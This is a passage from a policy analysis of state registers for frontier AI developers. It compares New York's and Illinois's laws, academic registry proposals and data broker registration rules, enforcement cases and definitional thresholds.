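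The authors also expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from those who "merit more careful scrutiny". The data broker registers give reason to doubt this, since many of the brokers missing from them had broken no law. A company's absence is suspicious only when officials already know that the law covers that company. To know this about an AI developer, they would need to know the size and capabilities of its models, which are the facts the registry is supposed to supply.

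The following year, Hadfield and three other researchers set out a fuller design in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). The registry would aim to monitor the technology, identify which models existing rules apply to, make new rules possible, and build expertise in government. Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, the compute and data used to train it, a broad description of its architecture, its security and the results of any safety tests. To limit the paperwork, developers could group related models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable ones.

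Enforcement would depend mainly on customers, who would have to verify that a model was registered before using it, with fines based on the developer's turnover as a backup. This suits companies that sell their models, since losing customers hurts them more than a small fine. It wouldn't affect a developer that uses a powerful model only internally, and McKernon and colleagues' design wouldn't require that developer to register the model. New York's ban covers such a developer but doesn't require it to disclose anything about the model.

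| Law or proposal | What it registers | When | Main information | Rule on operating unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1428 | Large frontier developers | By 1 January 2027; renewal every two years or on a change | Identity, offices, owners, contacts | Developer may not develop, deploy or operate |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2027; yearly renewal | Identity and contacts | Developer may not develop, deploy or operate |
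| California, SB 53 | Nothing | – | – | None |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Models above roughly GPT-4's level | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Size, training methods, data, capabilities | Nobody may deploy or use the model |
| McKernon and colleagues | New frontier models | Before public release; checks twice a year | As above, plus compute, security and test results | Users must check registration; developers face fines |

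McKernon and colleagues argue that their registry would only bring AI into line with other industries. Some of their examples fit well. Food companies give the US Food and Drug Administration their names, addresses and product categories, and a corporation that registers must name someone who can receive legal papers on its behalf. Other examples are much stricter. The US programme for dangerous pathogens includes inspections and background checks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's registry of radioactive products supports a system of licences. These examples show that governments often keep registers of dangerous things, but they are weaker support for a register without licensing, because in the most dangerous industries the register usually comes with permission and inspection.

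### Federal policy in December 2026

The federal government once had something close to a register of AI developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the Commerce Department on their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for regular reports. Illinois's law has the same compute threshold as the order, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

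Federal policy has since moved towards direct negotiation with the leading companies. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

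New York can require developers to file paperwork but can't withhold approval. Federal officials have in effect withheld approval without a public register or published criteria, so a developer worried about arbitrary government power has more to fear from the federal arrangement.

Congress has passed no law to register AI developers or training runs, and the best-known bills have other purposes. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of the largest models take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. This would identify the developers, but only as a by-product of testing. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according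 to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). A bill that Anthropic circulated would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

### Whether registration leads to licensing

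Critics who fear that registration will lead to licensing can quote its supporters. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" towards licensing where policymakers see a need for it. Their registry could also remove a developer for inadequate or deceptive disclosures. Nobody could then use that developer's models, so removal would work much like revoking a licence. In New York, Governor Hochul has already raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

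McKernon and colleagues reply that a registry should contain no licensing requirements or mandatory standards, but a future legislature doesn't have to respect that limit. Data broker registers tend to grow, as California's and Vermont's have. That growth has added duties for brokers, but after seven years in Vermont and six in California, neither state requires a licence or judges whether a broker is fit to trade. Each expansion also required new legislation, which gave opponents a chance to object.

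Drafters who want to reassure companies that a register won't lead to licensing can list all the required information in the statute and require the agency to accept any filing that contains it. New York has done neither. A legislature that does eventually want licensing would do better to argue for it openly, because companies that suspect a register is the first stage of licensing will oppose it as strongly as they would a licence.

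### Free speech

A duty to file a statement compels a company to speak, so it raises a question under the First Amendment. Courts are fairly lenient about requirements to disclose plain business facts. In *Zauderer* (1985) the Supreme Court let states require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement was reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. States have long required companies to file their names, addresses and agents, and most of section 1428 requires similar information.

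Duties to express a judgement are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children. The court held that the First Amendment applied even though the assessments were confidential. A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. In December 2025 the AI developer xAI brought a compelled speech claim against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

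A developer could make a similar argument about the RAISE Act's duty to describe how it assesses catastrophic risks. That argument would be harder to make against a form that asks for three phone numbers. Drafters can protect the register by putting it in its own section with a severability clause, so that it survives if a court strikes down the rest of the law. SB 315 has such provisions, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. No court appears to have ruled yet on the filing duties in New York or Illinois, neither of which has taken effect.

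### A patchwork of state registers

If every state copied New York, a developer might have to file 50 forms, pay 50 assessments and correct every form whenever a contact changed jobs. Data brokers already face a smaller version of this problem, since six states now have registers with different definitions, fees and deadlines. AI developers can cope much more easily than data brokers, because the revenue threshold alone excludes small companies and filing costs little compared with training a frontier model.

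The AI laws have also been unusually similar so far. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in those states as well as everywhere else. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world. This is a good answer to the complaint about conflicting rules, but it also weakens the case for a fourth register, because another state would collect the same names from the same companies.

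States could share the information they already have. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential safety reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Starting with registration filings would be easier because they contain fewer secrets. Illinois could accept a copy of New York's form, and each state could check its list against the other's.

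### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override state law, and the administration has been trying to get rid of state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an executive order in December aimed at overriding them, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and singled out laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. Levy reported in October 2026 that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

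An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law, and without a federal registration law, a list of names and addresses has little to conflict with. A federal statute is a stronger threat. Anthropic's leaked bill would have overridden some state laws, though the company later conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A clause displacing all state rules on frontier AI safety would probably end New York's register, but one aimed at testing or safety standards might leave it in place.

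States can prepare for a federal law by letting developers use federal filings to satisfy state duties. New York's RAISE Act allows this only for incident reports, if DIGIT designates an equivalent federal rule, so developers would still have to file under section 1428. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed goes further by letting a developer comply with the whole act through a designated federal law, if that law also requires independent audits. Neither route yet lets a developer register once for the whole country, because there is no federal register.

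## How companies fall outside data broker definitions

Whether a company missing from a register has broken the law depends on how the state defines a data broker.

A company can be lawfully missing from a registry because the definition clearly excludes it, and only a legislature can change that. If the wording is ambiguous, the company may have chosen the interpretation that saves it a fee. An agency can often settle a contestable reading like this by issuing a rule. Or the definition may clearly cover the company, which hasn't filed, through ignorance or on purpose. This is plain non-compliance and a matter for enforcement.

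### The four definitions

California's *Civil Code section 1798.99.80*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects people's personal information and sells it to third parties without having a direct relationship with those people. Vermont's definition uses almost the same words but also covers licensing. The Vermont Legislature's *No. 138* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, keeps that core wording. Oregon's law covers companies that collect personal data and sell or license it in organised form, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

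In 2025 the Texas Legislature rewrote its definition of a data broker to cover any business that collects, processes or transfers personal data it didn't get directly from the individual, if the business also meets a revenue or head-count test.

| | California | Vermont | Texas | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Collects and sells | Collects and sells or licenses | Collects, processes or transfers | Collects and sells or licenses |
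| Relationship or source | No direct relationship with the consumer | No direct relationship with the consumer | Data did not come directly from the individual | Exempts companies' data on their own customers and users |
| Knowledge | "Knowingly" | "Knowingly" | No test | No test |
| Size | Thresholds in the state's general privacy law | No test | Over 50% of revenue, or data on over 50,000 people | No test |

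California's size test is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of "business". As IAPP's *Data brokers* explains, a company has to register only if it meets at least one of the thresholds in the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). It must have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Because the last threshold applies to companies of any size, the test exempts only small firms that sell data as a sideline.

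### Direct relationships

California's statute doesn't define "direct relationship", and almost any company can point to some contact with the people whose data it sells. Those people may have visited its website once, or loaded someone else's page that contained its tracking code. CalPrivacy first defined the term in its *Proposed Text (Express Terms)* (2024), which it adopted unchanged. The version in its *Text of Regulations* replaced that definition on 1 January 2026.

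Under the current rule, a consumer has a direct relationship with a business only if the consumer has intentionally dealt with it to get, use or learn about its products or services. Asking the business to delete data or verifying one's identity to it doesn't count. Otherwise a broker could cite privacy requests as direct relationships to avoid being defined as a broker. A direct relationship also keeps a business outside the definition only for the data it collected through such dealings.

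Suppose a shoe shop is large enough to count as a business. The rule then works as follows:

- If the shop sells a list of its customers and what they bought, it isn't a data broker.
- If it buys data on its customers' incomes and uses that only for its own marketing, it still isn't one.
- If it resells the income data, it is a data broker for that data, even though everyone on the list is a customer.
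- If an advertising company puts tracking code on the shop's website and sells what it learns about visitors, the advertising company is a data broker, because the visitors meant to deal with the shop.

CalPrivacy's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024), which answers public comments on the agency's first rule, confirms that a business is a data broker if it collects and sells the information of even one consumer with whom it has no direct relationship.

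The first rule also ended a relationship after three years without contact. Supporters argued that a business should not be able to claim an exemption forever because of one old purchase. A commenter warned that companies might delete the records of users approaching the limit to avoid registering, though this would not have harmed privacy. CalPrivacy dropped the limit in the 2026 version. In *Draft FSOR Appendix A* (2025), its responses to comments on the second rule, the agency explained that people can already use the CCPA to make a company delete what they gave it, and that it wanted DROP, the state's deletion platform, to deal with data from elsewhere. A company can now sell details that a customer gave it ten years ago without having to register.

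Industry groups criticized both versions. They argued mainly that the legislature had meant to expose companies that consumers have never heard of, and that the agency had no authority to add familiar ones. Some predicted that nearly every company doing business in California would have to register. One gave the example of a retailer that lets customers enter a friend's address to send a gift, and so holds data on someone who never dealt with it.

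CalPrivacy replied that buying or holding outside data doesn't make a company a broker unless it also sells that data. It added that the Delete Act requires brokers to publish how many CCPA deletion requests they receive. Those requests apply only to data a company collected directly from the consumer, so the legislature must have expected some brokers to have customers of their own. This textual argument is fairly strong, but no court has ruled on it in the cases described below.

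Critics predicted that nearly everyone would register, but the register had just over 650 brokers in October 2026. Either the critics exaggerated or many newly covered companies haven't noticed that the rule covers them. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Morrison Foerster's *Think You’re Not a Data Broker?* warned in January 2026 that the new rule more clearly covers tracking providers and companies that add outside data to their own, many of which had not thought of themselves as brokers. Kelley Drye's *California Privacy Protection Agency expands the definition of "data broker"* had given a similar warning about the rule's first version.

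The consumer group Consumer Reports and the privacy group EPIC (2025) supported tying a company's relationship with a consumer to particular data. They argued that this stops brokers from forming superficial relationships with consumers to escape the law. It also protects consumers from deleting more than they want to. Under the earlier approach, someone who wanted a social media company to erase data it had gathered through tracking code on other websites might also have lost their account.

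The rule leaves open whether a company becomes a data broker by selling inferences about its own customers. A shop might work out from a customer's purchases that she is probably pregnant, and sell that inference. The shop would have produced the inference itself rather than collecting it from her or anyone else. A commenter asked CalPrivacy to confirm that selling such inferences doesn't make a company a data broker. The agency answered that the rule was clear enough but didn't give the confirmation, so a company could reasonably read the rule either way.

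Companies can avoid the definition more easily in other states. Vermont's present law lists past customers as an example of a direct relationship. From 2027 its definition will be narrower, according to Mondaq's *Vermont Just Changed the Rules for Data Brokers*. Texas's definition depends on where the data came from, not on whether the person is a customer. It covers the shop that resells income data, if the shop is big enough. But a tracking company could argue that its code collects data directly from a person when it reads that person's phone, an argument California has ruled out.

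### Companies that sell data on their own customers

Critics of the direct relationship test mainly object that it leaves out companies that sell data on their own users. Global Cyber Strategies' *Oregon's New Data Broker Registry* cites mobile apps that sell their users' locations, and calls their omission a common gap in state laws and bills. The exclusion is deliberate. Oregon Legislature's *Data Broker Transparency FAQ* says the state's bill applies to businesses with no direct relationship with residents, and CalPrivacy states that selling data its customers gave it does not bring a business under the Delete Act.

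Defenders of the test reply that people know which shops and apps they use and can send those companies a privacy request, but need a register to find the others. They also argue that a list of most businesses in the state would be useless to consumers. But someone who uses a weather app may not know that it sells their location, and so have no reason to send a request.

If an app sells its users' locations to a company that resells them, the reseller is a data broker and has to register. If the buyer instead keeps the data for its own use, as an insurer or a police department might, neither the app nor the buyer has to register. New Jersey's law also covers the app if it sells to a broker, so that law applies to far more companies.

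### Datamasters

California's definition protects only California residents, and the word "knowingly" lets a company argue that it didn't realise it was selling their data. Both points came up in the case of Datamasters, a Texas company that resells consumer lists, including lists of people with Alzheimer's disease or an addiction. CalPrivacy's *Order of Decision* (2025), which the agency's board adopted on 30 December, describes how the company's explanation changed.

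Datamasters missed the January 2025 registration deadline. It registered soon after investigators contacted it, but denied being a data broker and told them it did no business in California. The investigators pointed to a spreadsheet on its website that listed 204,218 available records of students in California. Datamasters then admitted it received Californians' data from its suppliers, but said it turned down customers who asked for that data. It had refused some of these orders between 2020 and 2025, citing California's privacy laws.

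The investigators then asked about nationwide lists. According to the order, the owner replied that the company had sold those lists without removing Californians. A few days later Datamasters hired lawyers, withdrew the owner's statements as "incomplete and inaccurate as stated", and claimed to screen every list it sold. It also removed the spreadsheet from its website.

Datamasters advertised a national database of more than 231 million people. About 12% of Americans live in California, so an unscreened copy would contain roughly 27 million Californians. A company that sells such a list can hardly claim not to know that it includes Californians. That claim is more plausible from a company that sells email addresses and has no information about where their owners live.

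Datamasters paid $45,000 in the settlement and admitted missing the deadline and receiving Californians' data. It neither admitted nor denied that it had sold unscreened lists or that it was a data broker, so the settlement is weaker support for CalPrivacy's position than a short summary of the case suggests.

The order requires Datamasters to stop selling Californians' data, rather than requiring it to register every year. If the company receives any of this data in a bulk purchase, it must delete it within 24 hours. For five years, it must also follow a written screening policy and keep records of customers who ask for Californians' data. The company may therefore lawfully stay off the register as long as it does what it had claimed to be doing.

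### Custom audiences

Much of the advertising industry works with "custom audiences", which are groups of people who match a description, such as those who often go to the gym. An advertiser pays to show advertisements to a chosen audience but may never see the names of the people in it. The company that assembles the audience can therefore argue that it sells advertising services, not personal information.

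CalPrivacy rejected that argument in its *Order of Decision* (2025) against ROR Partners, a Las Vegas marketing agency for fitness and wellness brands. ROR Partners advertised access to data on more than 262 million American adults, nearly all of them. It combined data from its clients, other health and fitness companies and data compilers, and used the result to make inferences about people. For example, someone who often visited a health club might be placed in a fitness audience and receive discount offers from nearby clubs.

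The order treats access to this information as part of what clients pay for, and therefore as a sale, even when it is bundled with marketing services. ROR Partners admitted all the findings, paid $50,000 and agreed to register.

The order's reasoning depends on clients receiving personal information or access to it. An agency that runs the whole campaign itself and gives the client only a report on how many people clicked has a better argument that it sold no data. The order doesn't address that case.

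CalPrivacy no longer argued the point in its *Order of Decision* (2026) against Cybba the following August. Cybba, a Boston company, offered audiences such as theatre enthusiasts and people who had previously bought a certain kind of product. It also used email lists and home addresses to build "look-alike" audiences of people who resemble a client's existing customers. The order describes all this as selling personal information. Cybba missed the 2025 deadline and registered after investigators contacted it, then registered on time in 2026. It admitted the findings and paid $52,400. Like the other two fines, this comes to $200 for each day the company was missing from the register. *CalPrivacy Announces Second Data Broker Enforcement Action in Less than a Week* (2026) presents the case as a simple failure to meet the deadline.

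The order gives no reason for Cybba's late registration. The company may have thought that it sold advertising rather than data, or it may not have known about the law. A marketing company that fails to register now, after the ROR Partners order, will find it hard to argue that it reasonably read the definition as excluding it.

All three companies settled and waived their right to a hearing and an appeal, so no judge has ruled on whether CalPrivacy interprets "sell" or "direct relationship" correctly. A company facing a $50,000 fine has little reason to challenge the interpretation in court, since the lawsuit would probably cost more than the fine. A challenge is more likely to come from a large technology or advertising company with more to lose from having to delete data.

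### Texas's revenue and head-count tests

Texas's original 2023 law covered only companies whose "principal source of revenue" was personal data they hadn't collected directly from individuals, as the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Data Broker Act* explains. A supermarket chain that earned most of its money from groceries could have resold data on five million people without registering. This narrow definition probably explains part of the gap between the two states' registers in April 2025.

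Later that year the legislature removed the phrase from the definition. Hunton's *Texas Amends Data Broker Law Definition and Applicability Thresholds* sets out the old and new wording. A company now has to register if, over 12 months, it passes either of two tests:

- It earns more than half its revenue directly from processing or transferring personal data that it didn't collect directly from the people concerned.
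- It earns any revenue directly from doing so with the data of more than 50,000 people.

The supermarket now has to register because it has data on more than 50,000 people, even though selling data brings in no more than half its revenue. A small list seller with data on 10,000 people and no other business also has to register, because all its revenue comes from data. A company can lawfully stay out only if it has data on no more than 50,000 people and earns at least half its revenue from another line of business.

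The same amendment added the word "directly" to the revenue tests. Privacy World's *Texas Legislature Amends Data Broker Law to Broaden Definition* (2025) argues that this narrows them. A marketing agency like ROR Partners could argue that its clients pay for campaigns, so it earns nothing "directly" from the data behind them. California has rejected the equivalent argument about "selling", at least in its own enforcement, but the Texas argument is still open to dispute.

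Texas also exempts service providers, according to FindLaw. These are companies that process data on another company's behalf, such as payroll firms. The exemption makes sense for payroll, but a company that processes data for clients and also uses it to build its own database may be tempted to describe everything it does as a service.

### Exemptions for data under other laws

California exempts companies "to the extent" that certain other laws cover them, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (the federal law on financial privacy), and insurance and health privacy laws.

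The usual argument for such exemptions is that companies should not have to obey two sets of rules for the same data. The argument is most convincing for credit files. Federal law already lets people see and dispute them, and if people could also delete them on request, anyone could erase a record of unpaid debts before applying for a loan. For health data, an exemption may change little. According to testimony to the Oregon Legislature on an earlier version of the state's bill, hospitals and others subject to federal health privacy law may sell patient data only in limited circumstances and with consent. They would then have a direct relationship with the patient, so they wouldn't be data brokers anyway.

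The argument for exempting companies covered by another law is weaker when that law serves a different purpose. A financial privacy law may require a bank to explain its practices to its own customers, but it doesn't give the public a list of who sells data. In comments to CalPrivacy, a supporter of the rules complained that brokers could claim a long list of exemptions, and that weak enforcement had left the register incomplete.

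The words "to the extent" limit the credit exemption to activities that the credit law covers. A credit bureau that also sells marketing lists is exempt for its credit files but is a data broker for the lists. The 2019 law, in the version that PocketLaw's *Section 1798.99.80* reproduces, already used the phrase, but attached it to consumer reporting agencies and financial institutions. *CA Delete Act Redline* (2024), from CDIA, the trade association for credit bureaus, shows that the Delete Act replaced "a consumer reporting agency" with "an entity". Any kind of company can now claim the credit exemption, but only for the covered activities.

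California also requires partly exempt brokers to explain their exemptions. When they register, they must name the types of data and the products that other laws cover, and estimate what share of the data they collect and sell is exempt. Industry commenters objected that the proportions change constantly and would confuse consumers. CalPrivacy answered that people need to know how much of their data a deletion request will apply to. The estimate also gives investigators a figure to question. But a company that considers itself wholly exempt doesn't register, so nobody sees its reasoning.

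Some data falls outside the definitions. Publicly available information isn't "personal information" in California, so a website that only republishes property records doesn't have to register. It's less clear whether the website must register if it combines the records to infer something new, such as a family's wealth. Commenters asked CalPrivacy to exclude such inferences, but it declined to add anything to the rule. According to Fox Rothschild's *Vermont Amends Its Data Broker Law* (2026), Vermont is moving from a short list of covered data to nearly all personal information. Like California, it will exclude publicly available data.

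Data broker definitions also commonly exclude data that no longer identifies anyone. Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 509.002* requires brokers using this exclusion in Texas to take reasonable technical measures to prevent identification and to publicly commit not to identify anyone. Without conditions like these, a broker could delete the names from a location database and call it anonymous, even though a phone that is at the same address every night is easy to link to its owner.

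### Corporate groups and trade names

Section 7602(a) of California's regulations prevents a group of companies from reducing its presence on the register by filing once for all of them. If a parent and its subsidiary each meet the definition of a data broker, each must register, and since 2026 each must also open its own DROP account.

Some businesses argued that separate registry entries for companies with the same branding would confuse consumers. One commenter suggested requiring separate entries only where consumers wouldn't connect the companies' names. CalPrivacy kept the requirement regardless of branding, partly to stop groups from arranging their companies to avoid the law and partly because subsidiaries may handle different data. One subsidiary might sell information about children while another sells only business contacts, and a joint filing would make it harder to tell which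 sells what.

In December 2025, CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory No. 2025-01* warned brokers about two ways of hiding their activities. Some used trade names or websites that they had left off their registrations, and others relied on the registration of a parent or affiliate. The advisory describes a registered company that used to trade as Alpha, has started using the names Beta and Gamma, and owns a subsidiary that also sells data. Under the regulations, the company must list Beta and Gamma on its own registration, while the subsidiary must register separately and pay its own fee.

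These details matter when someone receives a letter from Beta and searches the register for that name. If the company has listed only its legal name, the search finds nothing, and the person may conclude that Beta is breaking the law or that it holds no brokered data. Since 2026, brokers have also had to list every website through which they offer data broker services. CalPrivacy's *Final Statement of Reasons and Update to Informative Digest* (2025) explains that many brokers run several sites or have affiliates that hold the data.

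The advisory creates no new duties and doesn't bind the agency's board. But a broker that leaves out a trade name can no longer plausibly claim to have misunderstood the form.

From 2027, Vermont's new law won't count sharing data with an affiliate as selling it, an exception California doesn't have. Mondaq describes this as bringing Vermont into line with Texas. A company could buy data on strangers and pass it to a dozen sister companies for their own marketing without having to register in Vermont.

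### What drafters should expect

Companies will try to avoid any registration law through its tests for who must register, which concern a company's relationships, share of business, knowledge and location. These examples show that a company relying on any of these tests may be lawfully excluded, may be relying on a contestable reading of the law, or may simply be breaking it.

| Test | Lawful exclusion | Contestable reading | Non-compliance |
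|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | A gym in California sells its members' contact details | The gym sells its own guesses about members' health | A tracking company claims every visitor to its clients' websites as a customer |
| Share of business | A Texas consultancy earns 5% of its revenue from data on 20,000 strangers | A Texas agency charges one fee for advertising and the data behind it | A Texas retailer resells data on two million strangers and calls it a sideline |
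| Knowledge | A dealer in used computers sells a disk without realising that it holds a customer list | A seller of email addresses doesn't know which owners live in the state | A seller of nationwide lists avoids checking for residents |
| Place | A broker removes all residents of the state before selling | A broker removes residents by telephone area code, and misses those who kept an old number | An out-of-state broker sells residents' data and assumes that only local companies must register |

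Relationship tests give companies a reason to create a relationship. A broker could offer a free game or a prize draw and claim that everyone who enters is a customer. California ties the relationship to particular data instead of the whole company. This works better than a list of examples, because offering a game doesn't turn data from other sources into customer data.

A company can cross the threshold of a share-of-business test without changing how much data it sells. One that earns $40 million from data and $30 million from consulting is above Texas's 50% threshold. If it buys a call centre with revenue of $20 million, data falls to 44% of its revenue. Adding an absolute test, such as Texas's threshold of 50,000 people, keeps such a company on the register.

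Definitions that cover only companies that knowingly sell residents' data give companies a reason not to check where people live. California's regulations address a similar problem, but only for children's data, by treating a broker that willfully disregards a consumer's age as knowing it. Drafters could apply the same wording to residency, or presume that a nationwide list includes state residents unless the seller can show that it removed them.

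The statute should say that coverage depends on where the people in the data live, since companies like Datamasters tend to think first of where their own offices and customers are. If a company can avoid registering by keeping the state's residents out of its data, the law can require it to have a written screening procedure and keep records of the orders it turns down. An investigator can then check the procedure and records instead of relying on the owner's account.

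## Defining which AI developers must register

New York's register covers developers above two thresholds, 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue. Other laws could use research spending or a model's measured abilities instead, or let an agency decide which companies must register.

How broad the definition should be depends on what duties come with registration. Filing alone is a small burden, so a state that required nothing else could include some companies that pose no danger without doing much harm. New York uses one definition for everything, so every company that registers must also provide the safety framework and risk summaries and pay a share of the state's costs. Drafters who want a complete register could use a broad definition for registration and a narrower one for the expensive duties.

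### Training compute

Developers have to reserve chips before a training run, so they know in advance roughly how much compute it will use. A law that sets its registration threshold by training compute can therefore require them to register before the model exists. A threshold of 10^26 operations would also exempt nearly all developers, because a run that size costs about $140 million.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Its main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering by using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its attempts at a task score. Such models do better when they have longer to reason, but a threshold based on training compute doesn't count that time. A far smaller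 version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Dozens of small models working together may also be as dangerous as one large model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, or the part of a run that crashes and has to be restarted. Suppose a developer's final run takes 8 × 10^25 operations, the part that crashed took 1.5 × 10^25, and generating training data took another 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 if everything counts and 8 × 10^25 if only the final run does. New York's act mentions neither crashed runs nor synthetic data, so this developer could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to register. DIGIT, the office that keeps the register, could settle the question by rule.

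A developer can avoid a compute test by stopping training just short of the threshold, starting from someone else's model, training on a stronger model's outputs, or splitting a run into parts. Developers also do all of these to save money, so they are not necessarily attempts to evade the test.

A fixed threshold also covers more companies needlessly over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, a run of 10^26 operations would cost under $5 million after a decade, and many ordinary companies could afford one. California's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions to the legislature before 1 January 2027, according to *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). DIGIT can recommend changes in its annual reports, which begin in 2028, but it probably can't use its power to make rules implementing the act to change a number in the statute.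 The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself.

### Revenue

A revenue test can't define AI developers on its own, because a supermarket chain can also earn more than $500 million. It removes small companies from a group that another test has picked out, so its only possible error is leaving out companies that should register.

The most serious omission is a laboratory with plenty of money and no customers. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. Investment isn't revenue, so a company with that much money could pay for several runs of 10^26 operations without coming near New York's threshold. Officials may also know least about a laboratory that keeps its best model for internal research and so has little to sell.

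A company near the threshold could avoid registering without turning away customers, which few companies would do. The act doesn't define "gross revenues", and a developer that sells through a cloud company might record the full price customers pay or only its own share. A parent company could also reduce its stake in a laboratory until it no longer has control, and the parent's revenue would then stop counting toward the threshold.

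### Research spending and the case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace model-based thresholds with one based on how much a company spends. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A laboratory with investors but no customers would have to register if it spent enough, even before it had finished a model.

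Proponents of regulating companies instead of models give several reasons. Some of the worst failures have little to do with any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its security systems, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such failures. Other risks come from interactions between two models, neither of which would be dangerous alone. Rules about models also have to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult because developers constantly adjust and combine old ones, whereas companies change more slowly. American law regulates drugs one at a time, but it already regulates many banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly.

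This argument is persuasive about safety duties but less helpful for deciding who should register. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect few companies to be regulated, since they count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and officials can already name those firms. A register adds most for companies near the edge of the definition, where a $1 billion spending test is weakest. A company that spent $420 million on computing for a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and another $420 million on salaries and failed experiments, would still be $160 million below the threshold.

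The authors concede that a test like theirs could miss dangerous companies if powerful capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier. They have no full answer to this, but suggest that society would then have to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They also accept that a law could combine a compute trigger with duties on the whole company, which they call "a sensible, intermediate step". New York's act is close to this design.

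The simplest way for a company to avoid a spending test is through its accounting. It could book engineers' salaries as product development, or receive computing from an investor as credits and argue that it spent nothing. It could also divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts can look through such arrangements, including with the common control tests used in banking regulation, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. But their sample wording has no affiliates clause, so a drafter who uses it should add one.

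A spending test may also cover companies that don't need to register. A carmaker might spend $1 billion on general-purpose models for its vehicles without producing anything near the frontier. The sample wording is meant to exclude such companies by covering only work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models that can reason as broadly as a typical person. Both carmakers and frontier developers could dispute at length whether their work fits that description.

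### Measured capability and perplexity

Lawmakers are worried about what models can do, so they could require developers to register if tests show that their models have dangerous abilities. But a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, and perhaps not even afterward. Researchers also disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this rule would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Small developers would have to pay for tests just to show that they were exempt.

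A general measure of ability would avoid some of these problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models divide text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predict them one at a time. The loss is high when a model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Perplexity expresses the average loss on another scale, and lower is better. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. In natural logarithms, the usual unit for loss, this means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as a person guessing a coin toss.

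Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He wasn't designing a register, but a company would have the same reasons to manipulate its perplexity figure if a state used that figure to decide who must register.

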